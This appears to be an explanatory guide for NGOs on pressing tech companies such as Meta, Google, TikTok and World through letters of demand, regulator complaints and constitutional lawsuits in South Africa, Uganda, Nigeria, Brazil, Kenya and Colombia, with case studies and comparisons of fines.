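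On Monday 14 July, Judge Mudunwazi Makamu of the Johannesburg High Court ordered Meta and three of its officials to take down 30 Instagram profiles and six WhatsApp channels, stop whoever was behind the accounts from opening new ones, and reveal that person's identity, Daily Maverick reported. BusinessTech's *WhatsApp and Facebook owner in big trouble in South Africa* (2025) gives the deadlines as 19:55 that evening for the removals and noon the next day for the names, contact details and internet addresses.

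Meta told the technology site ITWeb that it had shut down the accounts it had identified and reported them to a US child protection centre (Mawson, 2025, *Meta closes child abuse accounts after SA court order*). But some of the listed channels stayed up for a time, new ones appeared every few minutes, and Meta did not reveal who was behind them.

Lawyers for Facebook South Africa, Meta's local subsidiary, wrote that the original letter had gone to the wrong address and should have been sent to the United States. In court papers quoted in Business Day's *Meta to face contempt of court for failure to act* (2025), Sadleir replied that Thabo Makenete, Meta's most senior official in the country, and another official had both confirmed receiving it. Neither, she said, had claimed to lack the authority to deal with it. She added that the subsidiary's lawyers would not provide a phone number or email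 address for Meta's legal department in California.

On the Tuesday the firm sent a second letter, demanding that Meta obey the order. On the Wednesday it applied to have Meta and Makenete held in contempt, which could have meant 30 days in prison for Makenete if they missed a new deadline on Saturday. Sadleir argued that Meta must be able to carry out the order because it had not denied this when asked.

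Meta settled on the Friday, before the court had ruled on contempt. Judge Makamu made the agreement an order of court, with these terms:

- Meta would permanently remove the accounts that the firm had reported, as far as technically feasible;
- it would hand over subscriber details for more than 60 accounts, within three business days according to BusinessTech's *WhatsApp owner agrees to hand over private data to South Africa* (2025), if the firm kept them from the public;
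- it would run a hotline to the firm for two years, for urgent child protection cases.

The Citizen's *Meta hands over user data in SA child pornography case* reports that a total of 12 channels and 58 Instagram accounts were deleted. Within a week, Sadleir told Daily Maverick that forensic teams had the identifying information. The reported terms do not include the ban on new accounts, and Sadleir conceded that Meta's systems could not meet some of the firm's demands.

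Court action fairly clearly caused the change here. Reports and a letter had no visible effect, most of the accounts were removed after the first order, and the names came only after the firm asked the court to threaten a named employee with prison. The fix is local and covers only accounts reported by one firm, and the hotline lapses in 2027. A consent order records what two parties agreed, so the law firm Michalsons overstates its effect in considering it a precedent for foreign companies that operate in South Africa. Meta did not lose an argument about jurisdiction and can still raise one in the next case.

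### The parts of a good letter

These cases suggest what a letter needs:

1. The right addressee. The letter should go to the parent company that controls the product, under its exact legal name, with copies to the local subsidiary and any local official. The judgment in the South Gauteng High Court's *Casilli v Facebook South Africa (Pty) Ltd and Others* (2022) notes that Facebook's South African company has its own legal personality.
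2. The sender, and the people on whose behalf the sender writes.
3. Dated facts, how the NGO gathered them, and their limits. Lawyers for the British group Good Law Project, writing to the regulator Ofcom about illegal posts on X, explained their method and said that they were making no comment on kinds of content they had not yet examined.
4. The law, with each provision tied to a fact that breaches it.
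5. A demand that an outsider could check. "Delete these 36 accounts" is better than "take child safety seriously". Easy steps should stand apart from difficult ones, so that the company can't use the difficult ones as a reason to delay everything.
6. A deadline with a date, an hour and a time zone. Removing a post might take a day, and redesigning a feature some weeks.
7. A direct question about whether the company is able to do each thing, since silence can then count against it.
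8. A request to preserve records. Companies routinely delete login data, and by the time a judge orders disclosure it may be gone.
9. The next step, with the court or regulator named and the date on which the sender will go there.

Proof that the letter was delivered needs as much care as its text. When the Dutch NGO Offlimits (2026) sued X and xAI over Grok, it used the official channel for service abroad and also sent copies by courier, registered letter and email. A letter of demand doesn't need to go through the official channel, and the other three methods cost very little.

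An offer to settle belongs in a separate letter marked "without prejudice", which in common-law countries generally stops either side from showing the offer to the judge. The letter of demand should not carry that label, because the NGO will want to show it in court. A demand can cite criminal law, as Moxii's did, but offering to keep quiet about a crime in return for compliance can itself be an offence.

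Publishing the letter puts more pressure on the company, but a mistake in it could be defamatory. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an NGO that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X meant to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to pay for its defence.

### Signs that a letter has failed

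Silence after the deadline is the clearest sign that a letter of demand has failed. A reply from a local subsidiary saying it does not run the product is nearly as clear, and the sender should write to the parent company the same day while treating the first letter as received. Other failures look more like progress. The company may thank the sender and describe its policies without answering the demand, remove the listed posts while identical ones appear, or switch off a feature only in some countries.

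Requests for more time are harder to judge, because some are honest. One extension in return for a written promise is reasonable. In Kenya in 2023, Meta and former moderators had 21 days to settle their dispute through mediation. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said that Meta kept asking for extensions and then refused to accept responsibility, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. An NGO that allows such delays for two months may lose the right to an urgent hearing, as the applicants before Judge Wright did.

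An NGO should therefore draft its court papers or complaint before sending the letter. If it can't afford to sue, the letter should name a regulator as the next step, and the NGO should file its complaint there the day after the deadline. A company that has seen one empty threat has less reason to answer the next letter. Moxii has probably lost any claim to urgency based on the events of January 2026, but it can test Grok again from South Africa and, if the feature still works there, send a new letter that sets a deadline.

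## Complaining to a data protection, consumer or competition regulator

An NGO whose letter of demand goes unanswered can complain to a regulator. The regulator contacts the company itself, so the NGO does not have to serve papers abroad. Four Ugandans complained to a regulator in November 2024 after Google ignored their letter, and a year later Google dropped its appeal against the regulator's orders. Other complainants have waited more than five years for a decision, or had no say when the regulator settled their case.

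### Filing a complaint

| Regulator | Who may complain | Highest fine | First appeal goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, data protection | Anyone | 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (roughly $10 million) per breach | The agency's own board |
| Kenya, data protection | The person affected, or somebody acting for them | 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | High Court |
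| Nigeria, data protection | The person affected, though the commission can act on other reports | 10 million naira or 2% of yearly revenue, whichever is higher | A judge, by judicial review |
| Nigeria, competition and consumer | Anyone | 10% of yearly turnover | A special tribunal |
| South Africa, data protection | Anyone | 10 million rand (about $600,000) | High Court |
| Uganda, data protection | Anyone | 60,000 shillings (about $17) for each day a company ignores an order | The minister for information technology |

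In some countries, and for some types of complaint, the complainant must approach the company first. Brazilians who petition the data protection agency, the ANPD, about their own data must show that they complained to the company and got no solution. Anyone can report a wider breach to the ANPD without taking that step, so an NGO will usually file a report. India's new data protection law requires users to use the company's complaints process first, but most of the law takes effect only in 2027.

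Writing to the company first is worthwhile even where the law doesn't require it. The four Ugandans had emailed Google's chief compliance officer about their concerns. According to DLA Piper's *Uganda data protection regulator clarifies compliance requirements for offshore entities* (2025), the regulator found that getting no reply had caused them "genuine distress".

The same conduct often breaks several laws, so an NGO can choose between regulators or complain to more than one. In Nigeria the competition commission fined Meta nearly seven times as much as the data protection commission did.

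The complaint file can be short, with much the same contents as a letter of demand plus proof that the company does business in the country. Uganda's regulator relied on a government budget report that listed Google among the digital businesses paying tax there, according to PPC Land's *Uganda orders Google to register as data processor in landmark privacy ruling*. An NGO can find a document like that without the company's help.

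Asking a regulator for compensation usually fails. Uganda's regulator, for example, held that it had no power to award compensation and sent the complainants to the courts.

Some regulators can order a company to stop a practice before they finish investigating. An NGO seeking such an order should show that waiting would cause harm that a later decision couldn't undo. Without one, the company can keep the product running while it answers letters and asks for more time, and it may then ask a court to suspend the final order during an appeal.

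### Cases that began with a complaint

Under Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019* (2019), the regulator must investigate every complaint, and regulations give it 30 days to resolve one. The four Ugandans complained on 8 November 2024 that Google had never registered as the Act requires and was sending their data abroad unlawfully. The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Office, held a hearing that month but missed the deadline. In February 2025 it told the complainants that it was seeking an amicable settlement with Google. *Activists sue Data Protection Office, Google over alleged Data Violations* (Matovu, 2025) reports that they petitioned the attorney general in April and asked the High Court on 22 May to make the office decide.

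The decision came eight weeks later, on 18 July. The lawsuit probably sped it up, but Google had also delayed the process. According to PPC Land, the office asked the company in March for an answer within 14 days and received one on 10 July.

The office found that Google had broken the law on both points. It gave the company 30 days to register, name a data protection officer for Uganda, and submit documents showing the legal basis for sending Ugandans' data abroad. It did not order Google to stop collecting data or to store it in Uganda. Registering costs 100,000 shillings, about $30, so Google was presumably objecting to the requirement rather than the fee.

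Google appealed, then withdrew the appeal on 5 November 2025 and committed to comply, according to HapaKenya's *Google commits to comply with Uganda's data protection law after court case* (2025). This news seems to come largely from the complainants, since Today Africa attributes its confirmation to a LinkedIn post by Frank Ssekamwa, the complainant who led the case. Neither report shows that Google has registered, but the Act opens the register to public inspection, so anyone in Kampala can check. No court has reviewed the decision and it doesn't bind regulators elsewhere, although HapaKenya calls the outcome a precedent for the continent.

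The result of a later Ugandan complaint is better documented. AdLegal, a consumer advocacy group, complained that WhatsApp was sharing Ugandans' data with its parent, Meta, without proper consent. On 20 February 2026 the same office partly agreed and issued five orders. WhatsApp did not appeal, and in July the office confirmed that the company had complied, according to Business Times Uganda's *WhatsApp Updates Privacy Policies After Uganda Data Protection Enforcement*. WhatsApp carried out three assessments of its data handling, strengthened its consent mechanisms and published a privacy notice specific to Uganda.

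The order seems to be the only plausible reason for a Uganda-specific notice, but the fix is modest. The office had accepted that WhatsApp could lawfully process the data it needs for messaging and security, and the reported changes mostly concern what WhatsApp tells and asks its users. It is unknown whether less of their data now reaches Meta.

The ANPD's case against TikTok shows how long a complaint can take. On 23 March 2021 the agency received a report that TikTok was collecting data from people who watched videos without an account. It first wrote to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, 13 months later. In November 2024 it ordered the company to suspend the feed for people without accounts and brought formal charges. ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução (Pub) nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026), the official report on the case, does not name the complainant. It does record that Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's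 rights organisation, asked in April 2025 to join as an interested third party and was allowed to make submissions. Other NGOs can make the same request when a regulator is already investigating.

On 25 August 2026 the agency published a fine of R$153.7 million, roughly $30 million, for five breaches involving children's and teenagers' data. The legal maximum for five breaches is R$250 million. The agency also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully. As ANPD (2026) describes it, the company's compliance plan for Brazil includes these changes:

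- accounts of users under 16 start on the strictest privacy settings, which only a parent or guardian can relax;
- people without an account can watch for no more than 12 hours and see no advertising;
- the feed without an account shows only material suitable for all ages, with very little personalisation.

ByteDance won a concession in the negotiation, because the agency had first told it to suspend the feed entirely for people without accounts. The company had ten working days from 24 August to appeal against the fine to the agency's board. It is not publicly known whether it did. In a separate appeal, the board has already approved the compliance plan, on condition that TikTok also meets Brazil's new age-checking rules.

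In Nigeria, an NGO's complaint led to a large fine, which the regulator later gave up. The Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative petitioned the Nigeria Data Protection Commission over advertising on Facebook and Instagram that profiled users without their explicit consent, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute*. After a 17-month investigation, the commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 and issued eight corrective orders. Meta asked a court to suspend the orders, but the judge refused in March, and Meta then sued to have them quashed.

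The two sides settled on 30 October 2025 and a judge adopted their agreement days later. The terms stayed out of the press until Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper, obtained certified copies. Its investigation, carried in allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), compared the settlement with the original orders:

| Original orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
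|---|---|
| Pay $32.8 million | No fine, but Meta pays the commission's lawyers |
| Get express consent before using data for behavioural advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Send no data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers |
| Stop collecting data about people who don't use Meta's services | Not specifically mentioned |
| Assess the effects of its algorithms on human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's general requirements for assessments |

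Meta admitted nothing, and the commission promised not to start new proceedings over the same matters. The commission's spokesperson defended the deal as a way to correct breaches instead of relying on fines, and said the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year privacy education programme with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that most of Meta's promises repeated duties it already had under the Act. He saw no strong evidence that Meta now treated Nigerians' data differently.

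The NGO whose petition started the case did not sign the settlement. An NGO in that position can ask early to join the proceedings and comment on any draft agreement, though a regulator may refuse. It can also support a separate lawsuit by users, who are not bound by the commission's promise. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that in September 2026, nearly a year after the settlement, a Lagos judge ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to profile them for advertising.

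### Cases that regulators opened themselves

A new Meta privacy policy that took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024 allowed the company to train its generative AI on Brazilians' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, including old photographs. Meta had paused a similar plan in Europe earlier that month after regulators objected. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, complained about the policy to the ANPD and to the federal government's consumer protection office.

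On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop the training immediately or pay a fine of R$50,000 a day. The agency said it had opened the case on its own initiative, but Idec had complained only days earlier, which gave the agency evidence of public concern. The European pause probably helped too, since Meta had trouble explaining why Brazilians should get less protection than Europeans.

The agency gave four reasons for acting before a full investigation:

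- Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using data without consent, which probably could not cover sensitive data such as a person's religion or health;
- it had not told users clearly what was changing;
- it had made objecting unnecessarily difficult;
- it was using children's and teenagers' data without adequate safeguards.

Meta called the order a setback for innovation and asked the ANPD to reconsider. In mid-July it switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The agency lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps and to offer a simpler objection form, which people without accounts could use too. Meta also had to wait 30 days after the notices before training, and exclude the accounts of under-18s until the agency decided the case.

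Brazilian adults therefore got a warning and an easier way to refuse, but Meta could still use the public posts of those who did not refuse. Children got more protection. The agency set these terms and they applied only in Brazil, so its intervention almost certainly caused the change.

The ANPD's role has grown since then. It has stopped Worldcoin from paying Brazilians for iris scans and has acted over Grok's sexualised images, and a 2025 law on children's online safety gave it new powers. Panho (2026) reports in *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil* that by August 2026 the agency had suspended live streams on Discord, a chat platform, and planned to check whether other platforms and AI tools were following Brazil's internet law. A Brazilian NGO can now take a complaint about a chatbot to a stronger agency than Idec could.

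Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy in May 2021, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). In April 2024 it rejected Meta's proposed changes as inadequate, and in July it fined the company $220 million. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million* reported that the commission accused Meta of, among other things, filing no data protection audit for two years.

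A tribunal upheld the fine on 25 April 2025 and ordered Meta to pay $35,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The conduct orders listed in Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal* required Meta to stop sharing Nigerians' WhatsApp data with Facebook and others, return to its 2016 terms on data sharing and get explicit consent before linking the data again. News Express' *Tribunal upholds FCCPC's $220m fine against Meta* reports that the tribunal struck out one of the commission's original orders for lack of a legal basis.

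Days later the BBC reported on court filings in which Meta warned that it might have to suspend Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. Meta cited "unrealistic" demands and nearly $290 million in fines from three agencies, the third of which regulates advertising (Nairametrics, *FCCPC reacts to Meta's threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine*, 2025). The competition commission called the warning a "calculated move" to stir up public reaction (Techpoint Africa, *Meta and FCCPC continue tussle*, 2025).

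Meta's services were still running in Nigeria two months after the payment deadline, and it was not publicly known whether the company had paid, Techpoint Africa reported. In September 2026 Meta was still negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the commission, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). There is no public sign that WhatsApp has gone back to its 2016 terms in Nigeria.

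Meta's warning may still have worked, since the data protection commission gave up its fine and detailed orders six months later. But the government had other reasons to settle, including the risk of losing in court, and nobody involved has said that the warning decided the matter.

South Africa's Information Regulator challenged the same WhatsApp policy. In March 2021 it told WhatsApp that the company needed its permission before using South Africans' phone numbers for a new purpose and linking them with data held by other Facebook companies. It also objected that Europeans had a more protective policy. WhatsApp went ahead, and the regulator considered going to court. It then conducted its own inquiry and issued an enforcement notice in 2024, more than three years after its first letter.

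WhatsApp contested the notice, and the two sides settled out of court in late 2025. WhatsApp agreed to explain more clearly to South African users how it handles their data. That is much less than the control over data sharing that the regulator sought in 2021. In the meantime, users had to accept the policy or switch to another messaging app, which few could do because their families, schools and customers were all on WhatsApp.

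### Fines and orders to stop

The Brazilian fine on Meta was R$50,000 a day. Over a year that comes to R$18.25 million, or about $3.3 million at the 2024 exchange rate. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, about $382,000 a minute, so it would earn back a whole year of daily fines in under nine minutes. Brazilian law also caps a daily fine at R$50 million in total, which Meta would have reached after 1,000 days. The same sum for other penalties gives these results:

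| Penalty | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's competition fine | $220 million | 0.11% | About 10 hours |
| Nigeria's data protection fine, later written off | $32.8 million | 0.016% | 86 minutes |
| Brazil's daily fine, for a year | About $3.3 million | 0.0016% | 9 minutes |
| South Africa's highest data protection fine | About $600,000 | 0.0003% | Under 2 minutes |
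| Uganda's daily fine, for a year | About $6,000 | 0.000003% | 1 second |

A company deciding whether to stay in a country looks at what it earns there, so local revenue is sometimes a better comparison for a fine than global revenue. Nigeria's data protection commission counted more than 60 million people whose data Meta processes. If each brought in a quarter of the $16 average for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, Meta would earn about $240 million a year in Nigeria, less than the $290 million in fines. The quarter is a guess, and Meta does not publish the true figure, but the estimate suggests that its warning about leaving was at least partly serious. A heavy fine in a small market may therefore push a company towards leaving rather than changing its product.

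Unlike a fine, an order to stop can delay a launch, cut off data that the company wants, or force engineers to build a separate version for one country. In Brazil, Meta could easily have paid the daily fine it faced, yet it stopped the training and agreed to new terms within two months. It presumably cared more about launching its AI products in a country with over 100 million Facebook users, and about not openly defying the regulator.

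Timing also matters, particularly for AI, because a company can't easily remove the influence of somebody's photographs from a trained model, and retraining from scratch is expensive. A fine two years later would have left Brazilians' posts in the model. The ANPD acted within a week of the policy taking effect, and the 30-day wait gave people time to object before training began.

India provides a similar lesson from the company's side. In November 2024 its competition commission fined Meta 2.1 billion rupees (about $25 million) over the WhatsApp policy and barred WhatsApp from sharing data with Meta for advertising for five years. The ban surely mattered more to Meta than the fine, and the company warned that it might have to withdraw features in India. An appeal tribunal suspended the ban within months, then struck it down in November 2025 but kept the fine. *WhatsApp Gets Partial Relief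 On Its Data Privacy Policy In India* (Sharma, 2026) describes the ruling as partial relief for the company.

Orders need to be enforceable, and experts disagree about what Uganda's regulator can do if a company ignores one. The law firm DLA Piper writes that it can impose administrative fines. Wanyama (2025) argues in *Ugandan Regulator Finds Google in Breach of Country's Data Protection Law* that it can't, and that its orders only declare what the law is. In its decision against Google, the regulator warned that disobedience was a criminal offence, punishable by the daily fine or up to six months in prison. A prison term would worry an executive living in Kampala more than Google's executives in California. The Act allows a fine of 2% of a company's yearly turnover, but only after a court convicts the company of certain offences, which include selling personal data but not failing to register.

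An NGO should begin its complaint with the order it wants the regulator to make, and ask for a fine if the company disobeys.

### What companies argue in their defence

Google told the Ugandan regulator that the rules on sending data abroad did not apply to it because it had no physical presence in the country. The regulator relied on the Act's coverage of anyone outside Uganda who collects data relating to Ugandan citizens. But Google's argument had some basis, because the section on transfers, according to Wanyama, refers to a processor or controller "based in Uganda". The regulator treated Google as a local controller because it collects data from users there. A judge might have read the section differently, but Google's withdrawal means that no judge has had to decide.

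Google also argued that it didn't have to register because the regulator had never published a list of exempt organisations. The regulator answered that everyone must register until it exempts them.

**"You have the wrong company."** In the Ugandan WhatsApp case, the regulator made Meta a party because WhatsApp's privacy policy disclosed that it shared data with Meta. Two Ugandan lawyers, Basoga and Wanyanga (2026), worry in *Why WhatsApp has been directed to stop processing Ugandan users data* that the same reasoning could reach an independent hosting firm that only stores the data. That seems a fair concern. An NGO can reduce the risk by explaining what the parent company does with the data, instead of relying on its ownership of the subsidiary.

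**"Users agreed to it."** ByteDance argued that people who watched TikTok without an account had entered a contract by accepting its terms in a pop-up. It said that teenagers were presumably under their parents' supervision, and that any use of younger children's data was incidental because TikTok does not allow them. The ANPD replied that minors can't make such a contract on their own. It also cited ByteDance's own figures, which showed that TikTok had removed more than 7.75 million children's accounts in Brazil in a single year. When ByteDance later proposed legitimate interest as a better legal ground, the agency held that the change could not excuse what the company had already done.

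Google argued that the Ugandan complainants had shown no specific harm, but the unanswered email defeated that argument. In the WhatsApp case, the regulator found no material harm in the traditional sense, but still issued orders because the unclear policy had impaired users' control over their information.

A company may argue that a complaint belongs with another regulator, as Meta did in its Nigerian appeal when it disputed the competition commission's power to act on privacy. The tribunal held that the commission could protect consumers even in industries that have their own regulator. The commission's joint investigation with the data protection commission presumably helped. An NGO that complains to a consumer agency should explain how the privacy breach also cheats consumers, for example by making them give up data to keep using a service they depend on.

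Meta argued that Nigeria's data protection commission had denied it a fair hearing, a right under the Nigerian constitution. The case settled before any ruling on that argument. The argument is dangerous for complainants because a company can win with it even if it broke the law. An NGO that finds new evidence during an investigation should send it to the regulator promptly and ask the regulator to let the company respond, even if that adds a month.

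## Suing on constitutional, privacy or consumer grounds

An NGO that sues, unlike one that complains to a regulator, keeps control of its case, and the judge has to rule unless the parties settle. Before filing, the NGO needs to know whether the court will hear the case, whether the right it relies on binds a private company, and what it will owe if it loses.

### Who may sue

Courts used to require that claimants had suffered the harm personally. Kenya's 2010 constitution dropped that requirement. Article 22 allows a person to sue over a breach of the Bill of Rights on behalf of a group, an association's members, the public or someone who can't act for themselves. Article 258 allows the same for any other breach of the constitution, and NGOs usually cite both. Article 22 also bars fees for starting a Bill of Rights case.

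Section 38 of South Africa's constitution has almost the same list, but it applies only to Bill of Rights cases. Judges there test a group's claim to be acting in the public interest by asking whether somebody else could reasonably have brought the case, how many people the ruling would affect and how vulnerable those people are.

In Brazil, only the bodies named in a 1985 law can bring a public civil action, so individuals can't. These bodies include public prosecutors, public defenders and associations that are at least a year old and exist to protect the interest at stake, such as consumers' rights. A judge can waive the one-year rule. Before it needs to sue, a new digital rights group should check that its own statutes cover the interests it may want to defend. If they don't, it can take its evidence to a prosecutor or an older association.

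In Colombia, any individual can bring a *tutela* over their own fundamental rights, but somebody else can file only if the victim is unable to. An NGO therefore usually finds a person with a strong case and helps them prepare the claim. The order normally protects that person alone. To protect a whole group, the NGO needs a slower claim, the *acción popular*.

### Whether the constitution binds a company

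Most constitutional rights were written to restrain governments, so companies often argue first that these rights don't apply to them. That argument is weakest in Kenya, where article 20 of the constitution makes the Bill of Rights binding on "all State organs and all persons". But Kenyan judges expect claimants to use up other remedies first, such as a complaint to a regulator.

Section 8 of South Africa's constitution is more limited. A right binds a private person or company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", which depends on the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. Privacy and dignity are easy to apply to companies, which can respect both by leaving people alone, but rights that require spending, such as the right to housing, are hard to apply. Where parliament has passed a statute to protect a right, judges also expect the claimant to rely on that statute.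 A South African whose data a company misuses would therefore sue under the Protection of Personal Information Act, which doesn't require proof of negligence. Section 8 is more useful for harms that no statute covers well.

A Colombian can bring a *tutela* against a private organisation only in certain situations:

- it provides a public service;
- its conduct seriously and directly affects the interests of the community;
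- the claimant is subordinate to it, as an employee is, or defenceless against it;
- the claimant has asked it to show, correct or delete personal data, and it has not done so.

For a user of a platform or chatbot, the last is the easiest to prove, because a copy of the unanswered request is enough. Defencelessness is easier to dispute. The Constitutional Court has accepted that people attacked on social media are defenceless, but usually in cases against whoever wrote the post.

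In Brazil the question seldom matters, since the consumer code and the data protection law bind companies directly.

### Who pays if the claim fails

In South Africa the loser usually pays part of the winner's legal costs, and a few days in the High Court against a company with senior lawyers can cost millions of rand. Biowatch, an environmental group, sued for government information about genetically modified crops and won much of what it asked for, but the judge ordered it to pay the costs of Monsanto, a seed company that had joined the case. The Constitutional Court reversed that order in *Biowatch Trust v Registrar, Genetic Resources* (2009). It held that someone who sues the state over a constitutional right should recover their costs if they win and normally pay only their own if they lose. Frivolous or plainly improper claims don't get this protection.

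The Biowatch rule covers cases against the state. An NGO that sues only Meta or X takes the ordinary risk of having to pay the company's legal costs if it loses, although the Constitutional Court has sometimes spared the loser when a dispute between private parties raised an important constitutional question. The NGO could also sue the minister or regulator in the same case for failing to act, which would make the rule more likely to apply as long as the claim against the official is genuine.

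In Brazil, an association that loses a public civil action pays no legal costs unless it acted in bad faith. This makes large claims possible, since the loser of an ordinary Brazilian lawsuit usually owes the other side's lawyers between 10% and 20% of the amount in dispute. In Colombia, someone who loses a *tutela* pays costs only if the claim was reckless. Kenyan judges have discretion over costs, and in public interest cases they often leave each side to pay its own lawyers, so even the winner may have legal bills.

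### Worldcoin in Kenya

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, issues a digital ID meant to prove that its holder is human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and Tools for Humanity runs it. To get the ID, a person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and irises. In Kenya the company offered 25 crypto tokens, worth roughly $50, for a scan. Large crowds queued at a Nairobi conference centre in 2023.

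Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had already been trying to restrain Tools for Humanity for a year. It discovered in March 2022 that the company was collecting sensitive data without registering, and in June it told the company to restrict the processing. In September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would carry on, according to the judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). The government suspended the scans in August 2023. The commissioner also got a court order that month to stop the collection and preserve the data already gathered, according to *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (IAPP, 2023).

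On 25 August 2023 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan NGO that litigates on the constitution, joined the Law Society of Kenya and three human rights and governance groups in asking the High Court for judicial review. Judicial review is normally used to challenge official decisions, but the claimants used it against four World companies, registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and their Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus. They also named the commissioner and three other public bodies.

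World's side argued that the NGOs had no standing because none of them had been scanned, and that they should have complained to the commissioner first. Judge Roselyne Aburili rejected both points on 5 May 2025. She held that Articles 22 and 258 gave the NGOs standing, and that they had no complaint to make to the commissioner because the Data Protection Act allows only a person whose data is at stake to complain. It therefore helped that no scanned person was among the claimants, since the judge might have sent such a person to the commissioner first.

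Platinum De Plus argued that judicial review does not apply to private companies. The judge, relying on article 20, held that it does if the company has violated constitutional rights. The companies also objected that nobody had served them abroad, but they raised this only at the end, after their Nairobi lawyers had argued the whole case.

She found that the companies had broken the law in several ways. Some had never registered. The companies had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, the risk study that Kenyan law requires before a company processes sensitive data on this scale. They had sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected there. Kenya's communications authority had not approved the Orb. People had not validly consented, partly because of the tokens and partly because Orb operators sometimes accepted the terms on users' behalf.

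Her three main orders:

- quashed the companies' decision to collect the data;
- barred them from collecting more without a proper impact assessment, or in exchange for tokens;
- gave them seven days to erase everything collected with the Orb in Kenya, under the commissioner's supervision.

The second order is a conditional ban on further collection, although Techpoint Africa reported it simply as a ban. World could return if it registered, did the assessment and stopped paying participants.

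Suing the commissioner proved useful because the commissioner supported the NGOs and supplied the correspondence with the company. The judge said the commissioner's account and evidence persuaded her. An NGO would have struggled to get the 2022 emails on its own.

The judge's reasoning about payment is open to criticism. World said people took part voluntarily and knew what they were doing. Medical researchers also pay volunteers, and a rule that poor people can't consent to anything for $50 would be insulting. The judge wrote about what participants "might feel", which is weak support for a finding about several hundred thousand people. But the ruling doesn't depend on payment alone. Even an unpaid user could hardly have given informed consent when an operator clicked "accept" for them.

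### Whether World deleted the data

The seven-day deadline passed on 12 May 2025. More than eight months later, in a notice dated 20 January 2026, the commissioner confirmed that Tools for Humanity had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyan citizens (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). She had told a parliamentary committee in May 2025 that her office was working with the company on the deletion.

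No outsider has checked that Worldcoin deleted the data. TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023* notes that the commissioner did not disclose how many people the company had scanned or how much data it had held. Techpoint Africa puts the number of people scanned at over 300,000. Members of parliament asked in mid-2025 how anyone would verify the deletion independently, and Dawan Africa's *Worldcoin confirms deletion of Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* describes public verification as limited. The data was on Amazon's servers in South Africa, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, so Kenyan inspectors could not simply go and examine it.

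The notice also mentions only citizens, which would leave out refugees and foreign residents, although the judge ordered the companies to erase data from everyone scanned in Kenya. This may be loose drafting. A more serious question is what counted as biometric data. World turns each iris photograph into a numerical code, which it has at times split into fragments held by different parties. A company that considers these fragments anonymous could delete the photographs, keep the fragments and believe it had complied. How the commissioner dealt with this is not publicly known.

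The judge assigned supervision of the deletion to the commissioner and closed the file, although the Katiba Institute welcomed "the High Court's supervision" of it. The claimants had asked for a structural interdict, an order requiring the defendant to report its progress to the court, but the judge did not grant one. It would have allowed them to read the company's report and question it.

Even so, the deletion is a real result, and the court order almost certainly caused it. The commissioner's instructions in 2022 had not been enough. A criminal inquiry had also ended without charges, which Kagonye says cleared the way for World to resume. The NGOs largely won, but the judge left each side to pay its own costs for the 20 months of litigation.

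### World and the regulators

Several regulators reached similar conclusions about World, mostly without a lawsuit by an NGO.

| Place | Who acted | When | What they ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Data protection authority | March 2024 | Temporary stop |
| Hong Kong | Privacy commissioner | May 2024 | Stop scanning |
| Brazil | ANPD, the data protection agency | January 2025 | No payment for scans |
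| Kenya | High Court | May 2025 | Erase the data; no new scans without an assessment or for tokens |
| Colombia | SIC, the consumer and data authority | October 2025, final in June 2026 | Close all operations and erase sensitive data |
| Philippines | Privacy commission | October 2025 | Stop processing |

Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, also lists Portugal and Indonesia.

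Brazil's ANPD moved quickly, opening its inquiry in November 2024 and banning payment about ten weeks later. On 11 February 2025 it rejected an appeal and refused to give Tools for Humanity 45 more days to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority issued a ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation*. The company then proposed changes that it said would satisfy the order. The agency's directors were not convinced, and in March they threatened a daily fine if the company went ahead on those terms. ANPD's *Voto Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025) records a further request to resume payment in a revised form, which the agency refused that August for lack of sufficient evidence.

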